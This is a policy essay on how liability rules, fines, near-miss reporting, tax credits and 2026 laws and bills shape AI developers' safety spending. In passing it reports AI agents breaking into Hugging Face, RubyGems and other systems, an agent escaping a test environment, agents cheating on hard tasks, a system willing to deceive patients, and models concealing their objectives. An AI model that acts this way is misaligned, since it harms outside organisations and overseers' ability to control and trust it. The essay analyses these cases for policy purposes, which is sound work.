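The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a scheme that developers could predict more easily. It uses a list of danger signs, and damages rise by a fixed formula with the number of signs present in a failure. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil objects that weighting the signs equally is arbitrary and that many of them are matters of degree. He would accept a fixed formula if it tracked the risk well and jurors could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think one exists yet. If it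 rewarded the right precautions, a crude formula would probably increase safety spending more than a subtle one whose results nobody could predict.

American courts are unlikely to make this change themselves. Weil notes that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, scholars much better known than he is, proposed a related reform of punitive damages decades ago and courts did not adopt it. He thinks legislation is more realistic, and it would also let developers know the rule before the first case.

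### Would developers remove the danger or just the warning?

One objection is that developers would try to eliminate the small failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could forbid its system to recruit patients without finding out why it was willing to deceive them. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that this worries him, but that the elasticity condition is meant to prevent it. He argues that reducing compensable harm alone would not lower the expected punitive damages unless the developer eliminated such harm completely.

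Whether that reply succeeds depends on how the jury calculates C<sub>T</sub>. Suppose the clinical-trial failure had only a 10 percent chance of happening, and the jury awards $2 billion if it does. Beforehand, the developer expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm. Halving the chance of the small failure halves the expected punitive damages to $100 million, so the developer profits from suppressing the warning even if a catastrophe is as likely as before.

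The formula as Weil defines it avoids this. C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected beforehand, which is a 10 percent chance of $10 million, or $1 million. The punitive damages are then $20 billion, and the developer expects to pay the full $2 billion. If the developer halved the chance of the small failure, the award would double and the expected payment would stay the same. But Weil also suggests that jurors could estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system actually did, which is much easier but brings the award back to $2 billion. The stricter calculation requires jurors to estimate how likely the small failure was, and an award of $20 billion or $40 billion might be more than the developer could pay.

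Weil's proposal therefore works best where small failures are likely to come before a catastrophic one. He says that developers need only expect such failures, and ideally they would take enough care never to have to pay. The threat of a penalty has little effect if they are confident that a system will either work or fail catastrophically. Weil sees no strong reason to think this likely, but he accepts that it would require other policies. He would also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

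### Keeping near misses in the open

Unlike the clinical trial, most near misses at an AI developer would have no victims who could sue. For example, an agent might get out of its test environment, and an engineer might shut it down before it reached anything important. The regulator and other developers could learn a lot from that event, but they would hear of it only if the developer told them.

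Suppose the lesson from a near miss would save society $10 million a year in expected harm. If the regulator fines developers $5 million for each near miss it learns of, and almost never learns of one unless the developer reports it, the developer saves about $5 million by not reporting. The fine therefore mostly penalizes reporting.

Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such incidents and removed the names. The aviation regulator waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reports an unintentional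 violation within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots have since filed more than a million reports, which shows that they are willing to report. It doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, because aviation became safer in many other ways over the same period. AI developers may also have less reason to report than pilots do. An air traffic controller may have seen a pilot's mistake on radar, so the waiver protects the pilot against a real chance of punishment. If nobody outside the developer saw what its agent did, the developer is less likely to be punished and gains less from a waiver.

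Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for letting an agent break into outside computers is $100 million and the regulator discovers one case in ten, so the expected fine is $10 million. If the regulator fines developers slightly less than $10 million when they report themselves, they will do so. They still have almost as much reason to prevent the break-in, and the regulator no longer has to investigate the reported cases. The Environmental Protection Agency received 11,000 late reports about toxic chemicals by offering reduced penalties, which suggests that companies respond to such offers.

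Lowering a developer's fine for reporting a safety problem may not be enough to encourage reporting, because the report may also help victims sue. If reporting adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing a $500 million case, it raises the developer's expected damages by $25 million, and cancelling a fine smaller than that would not make up for it. The law could keep such reports out of court, as NASA's confidentiality partly does for pilots, but some victims would then lose evidence they need.

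The other difficulty is that a developer can report only the near misses it knows about. One that doesn't monitor its agents will know of few, and a discount for reporting gives it little reason to start looking. Liability already discourages developers from looking for dangers, and Ramakrishnan adds that a record of known dangers can expose them to punitive damages as well as ordinary ones. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone and either failed to discover and disclose the incident or had not hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, the directors of a company that had not hired such investigators might be personally liable.

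These penalties rightly make developers pay more for ignorance of their risks, but they apply only when a victim wins a case, so they add little where the worst outcome is a near miss that nobody hears about. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability can fully offset the incentive not to look, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check. A sensible rule for near misses would fine developers for failing to monitor, but impose little or no fine for what the monitoring finds.

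### Taxes and tax credits

A government could also reward safety work directly. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) estimates that developers invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making AI more powerful as in making it safe. It argues that American politicians will not penalise developers for this imbalance while they believe the country is racing China. The tax system can avoid this obstacle by making safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. The paper proposes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

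A credit makes each precaution cheaper. Without one, the developer with $20 billion to lose spends $69 million a year on safety. A 25 percent credit would raise that to about $98 million. Reaching the ideal $230 million would take an 80 percent credit, which would cost the government $184 million a year. That would still be worthwhile, since the extra $161 million of safety spending would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year.

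The bargain depends on the money going to safety. A credit rewards spending, so it gives the developer no reason to choose precautions that work over ones that merely qualify for the credit. If the developer also claimed $230 million of ordinary product work as safety research, the government would pay another $184 million without getting any more safety. Tax inspectors would struggle to prevent this, because the same work often makes an agent both safer and easier to sell. A research credit also doesn't compensate a developer for the sales it loses by postponing a launch.

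Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's other two measures depend on audits or evaluations to determine which products are secure and which developers are unsafe, so they can work only as well as those assessments do. Taking back a credit after a failed audit could be a useful conduct penalty. If the credit were taken back only after a disaster, the developer would lose a few hundred million dollars on top of damages it already could not pay.

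A tax on the risk itself would not require defining safety research, but the government would have to estimate each developer's risk. It could instead tax something it can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of dangerous capabilities the model has. Weil tells AXRP that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how carefully their developers built them. In the worked example, a developer that spends $230 million on safety imposes $100 million of expected harm a year, and one that spends nothing imposes $1 billion. A tax on computing power would charge both the same amount if their models were the same size.

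Weil adds that if officials could measure the risk accurately at release, they could allow or forbid the release instead of taxing it, though he accepts that a tax might still be useful where the system's benefits are uncertain. A tax may also need less accuracy than he implies. The developer with $20 billion to lose would spend $161 million a year under a tax that reflected half of every reduction in risk, more than twice the $69 million it spends under strict liability. But if the tax replaced liability and reflected only the failures that standard tests cover, the developer would spend $115 million and leave the risk at 0.55 percent. The risk is slightly lower under strict liability, at 0.5 percent, even though the developer spends less, because it has as much reason to prevent failures that nobody has written a test for as those the tests cover.

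## What penalties do AI developers face today, and have they changed safety spending?

In 2024 California nearly gave its attorney general the power to penalise AI developers for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test each model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and consider guidance from a new state agency. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees said that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

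In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it refused to support the bill unless legislators dropped most of what it called "pre-harm enforcement" and focused on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Its main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A new agency that had never built such models might require the wrong things.

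Under Anthropic's plan, developers would publish a safety protocol but decide its contents themselves. The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor protocol could share liability even if a terrorist or other user had helped cause the catastrophe.

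Under the plan, honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", which the letter lists as an advantage. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, this freedom is the main weakness of penalties imposed after harm. The plan also relied on negligence, so a court would have to decide what good practice had been at a time when, by Anthropic's account, the industry was still working it out.

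Critics replied that no developer could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. Under the risk formula used earlier, a developer with $5 billion would spend nothing to prevent a $400 billion catastrophe, although the ideal spending is $369 million a year. The critics preferred penalties for unsafe conduct, like those for nuclear plants, or compulsory insurance with a high limit.

This objection is now somewhat weaker for the richest developers. With $237 billion in liquid assets, Anthropic would spend $317 million a year on the same risk.

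Legislators accepted part of Anthropic's plan. They dropped the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom in August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about state rules for the compulsory audits.

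The second letter also warned that transparency alone would not be enough, because companies could publish very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. It suggested adding stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or regulation through insurance. It said prescriptive rules might make sense once good practice was better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Two years had passed by August 2026, but it is unclear whether the science has advanced that quickly. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

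California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | What sets off the penalty | Maximum | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
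| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Breaking duties such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, or denying the regulator information or access | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product, including software, that injures someone or damages private property or data | None | Victims, in national courts | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
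| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, failing to report a serious incident, or making false statements | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breaking similar duties to publish and report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| Ordinary American tort law | Harm caused by negligence and, in some cases, by a defective product or an especially dangerous activity | No general limit | Victims, mostly in state courts | Already in force |

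The European fine is the only one in the table that depends directly on how well a developer manages risk. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft, so the Commission can fine a company whose safeguards are poor even if its paperwork is complete. It can also order the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

Europe's new product liability directive imposes strict liability, but victims must still show that the product was defective, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A shopkeeper in the payment-network example could not use it to claim for three days of lost sales. American courts, too, often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they had no prior relationship with the defendant. So the developer might never have to pay damages for most of the $2 billion in that example, even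 if it had plenty of money and everyone knew its agent was responsible.

The law firm Leake & Andersson's note *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the future of these claims in the United States as uncertain, partly because President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order doesn't settle who pays when an AI product hurts someone.

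Contracts can also change who pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers has made its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In Tsoy's model, such a transfer would matter little, because the provider would have to lower its fees. The shopkeeper, who never signed the contract, can still sue the developer. But if the developer can recover the money from its customer, it has less reason to make the agent safe, unless customers know enough about the danger to demand a lower price.

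### Are the fines large enough to matter?

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, according to the AI blogger thezvi, citing Bloomberg. At that rate, it takes in enough to pay the largest SB 53 fine for one violation in about eight minutes and the largest RAISE Act fine in about 24 minutes.

The European limit on fines is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, or 18 hours of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the limit for a fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

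A small fine can still be enough to make a developer comply when compliance is cheap. Suppose writing and publishing a safety framework costs $200,000 and the regulator catches half of the companies that don't publish one. The expected fine under SB 53 is $500,000, so a company that cares only about money would publish. The same fine would not persuade a developer to accept a month's delay that costs $100 million in sales. The fine is also far below the $160 million that the tanker formula gave for skipping an important test when the developer had $20 billion to lose.

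Publicity may add to a fine's effect, as it did when OSHA issued press releases about its fines. A developer found to have lied about its safety tests might lose customers and staff worth far more than $1 million. A developer could also be fined for more than one violation, but even 100 violations would cost at most $100 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

A more basic weakness of fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks is that they can avoid the fine by promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that Anthropic removed its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. He adds that it was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally. Both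 changes are what one would expect if a company's promises could lead to fines, and they resemble the danger Anthropic itself described in 2024. Anthropic may have had other reasons for them, such as the fear that a careful company would fall behind.

### Bills that would change the penalties

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Several bills would create new penalties, but their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

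Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. State and federal attorneys general could go to court to stop an attempted attack.

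Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, even though Hawley's summary of his aim, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. Developers would therefore face the uncertainty that comes with any negligence standard. The words "had reason to know" make it harder for a developer to escape liability by not testing its agent for hacking skills. Murphy also wants executives to face prison, which neither a lack of assets nor insurance would protect them from.

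At a hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley predicted that developers would "maybe" pay "a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He offered no evidence for this prediction.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims, states and the federal government sue. The table of contents in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also lists a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which seems aimed at contract terms like those Dickinson Wright describes. According to the committee's summary, the act would cover any lawsuit begun after it passed, whenever the harm or the conduct behind it took place. Although liability cannot change past conduct, a developer that thinks such a law is likely already has a reason to be careful,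 because the law could apply to a system it releases today.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies more on supervision. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". For a rich developer, a suspension could be a much heavier penalty than a fine. If Anthropic had to withdraw a model that brought in half its revenue, it would lose about $91 million in sales a day. Developers would also have a reason to fix problems quickly, since the losses would continue until the order was lifted.

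The original version of the act would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September senators were working on another draft that would have created a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

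Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president and has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so developers can't easily predict which of these bills will pass. Wiener, one of the winning Democrats, wants to fine developers that break independently verified safety standards, which would go further than SB 53. The White House relies on a voluntary agreement it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

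Some state bills would reduce what developers owe. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have limited their liability for critical harms. A legal limit has the same effect as a shortage of assets, so a $10 billion cap on damages for the $100 billion disaster would remove even Anthropic's liability incentive to spend on safety. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private regulator a defence against some lawsuits. That might increase safety spending if certification were harder to earn than a court's approval, and reduce it if certification were easier.

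### What do developers say they spend?

Developers publish very little about their safety budgets, though they publish a good deal about their safety policies. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to thezvi.

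Neither total separates safety from other work. If 1 percent of that computing went to safety, the cost was about $90 million in six months; if 10 percent did, it was about $900 million, and an outsider cannot tell which is closer. Without comparable earlier figures, even an exact number for 2026 would not show whether a new law had raised safety spending.

Thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its work and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be because the prospectus is written for investors, and a company selling shares has reason to describe safety as good business. When lobbying for a lighter law, a company has reason to stress how much it already spends on safety.

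In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether it kept this promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received that much. No regulator could fine OpenAI for this, because the promise was voluntary. Under SB 53, a similar promise in a published safety framework might be enforceable, which gives developers a reason to leave such figures out.

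The other visible form of safety investment is delay. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, the Indian Express reports. A delay has a date and outsiders can sometimes see it, so it is easier than a budget to compare with changes in the law.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI called this the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models, and blamed models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on the software registry RubyGems, which involved hundreds of packages and forced RubyGems to suspend new registrations. Dickinson Wright also says that agents targeted an Australian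 government website containing health information and reportedly tried to hack two American agencies.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In a letter to Congress, the company said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence that the models had bad goals. Thezvi notes that it later retreated from the letter.

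Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run of that type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused more training and dropped plans to release a new model in October.

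| Date in 2026 | Incidents and responses | Changes in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | | SB 53 takes effect in California |
| May | Attack on RubyGems | |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | |
| 2 August | | The European Commission can begin fining developers of general-purpose models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause | |
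| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses | |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves a release | |
| 1 October | | Hawley and Murphy announce their bill |

There is no sign that any court or regulator had penalised either company for the incidents before these pauses began, though the threat of penalties alone may have influenced the decisions to pause. Nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without SB 53, so the ones that happened do not prove that it failed.

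The pauses probably cost too much for fear of a state fine alone to explain them, though fear of a European fine, a large lawsuit or a government order to stop could. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $690 million on computing every two weeks. If a two-week pause at a company of that size left a tenth of its computers idle, it would waste about $69 million, which is 69 times the largest SB 53 fine for one violation. The true cost may have been lower, since the companies could use the computers for other work.

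### Why did the developers stop?

Each company had several reasons to pause that were unrelated to legal penalties. Businesses would have to trust an agent with their passwords, so one that breaks into other companies' systems is hard to sell to them. An agent that cheats on hard tasks may also learn less of what its developer wants to teach it, so fixing the cheating could improve the product. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and another break-in just before the sale could have been expensive.

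Conviction is another possible reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Someone who believes that might pause training even without the threat of legal penalties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers his critic by listing costly choices the company has made, including supporting SB 53, delaying a model called Mythos, and filtering out dangerous biology so aggressively that the company lost business. He concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for every choice. Thezvi accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

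Both companies may also have hoped that a voluntary pause in August would influence the law, either by persuading Congress that harsher rules were unnecessary or by showing that rules were practical. If so, the threat of future penalties changed their behaviour, but only while legislators were paying attention, so a developer that paused to head off a bill might stop pausing once the bill had failed.

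Competition limits how much any of these motives can change what developers do. Thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but to slow its work further only if the whole industry does.

### What evidence could separate the motives?

The first need is for every developer to prepare regular figures on safety staff, computing power and delays, using the same definitions. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked senators in September for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work. Incident reports alone would leave out most of what a developer spends. Delays may be the most practical place to start, since a developer could record each release's planned and actual dates and the reason for any change.

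With those records, researchers could compare how developers behave just before and just after a penalty takes effect. Europe's new liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If developers rushed out their riskier products just before that date, or tested them for longer just after, this would suggest they took liability seriously. A single early release would be weak evidence, because companies also rush to beat rivals and sell before Christmas.

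A better test would compare spending on different dangers within the same company. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make developers liable for hacking by their agents but not for helping someone make a biological weapon. If it passed and developers then spent much more on safeguards against hacking while their spending on biological safeguards hardly changed, that would suggest liability caused the increase, because a general rise in concern about AI or a more cautious chief executive would probably have affected both. But the break-ins also drew attention to hacking, so researchers would need spending figures from the months between the incidents and the vote to separate their effect from the law's.

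Internal documents could show what executives were thinking, as DuPont's did. The most useful would be the papers a board reads before a release, especially any containing an estimate of what an accident would cost the company. Victims' lawyers usually obtain such papers only after something has gone wrong, but a regulator with access to every developer's release decisions could compare careful companies with the rest before a disaster. The regulator would have to keep the papers confidential, because executives might otherwise stop writing down their concerns.
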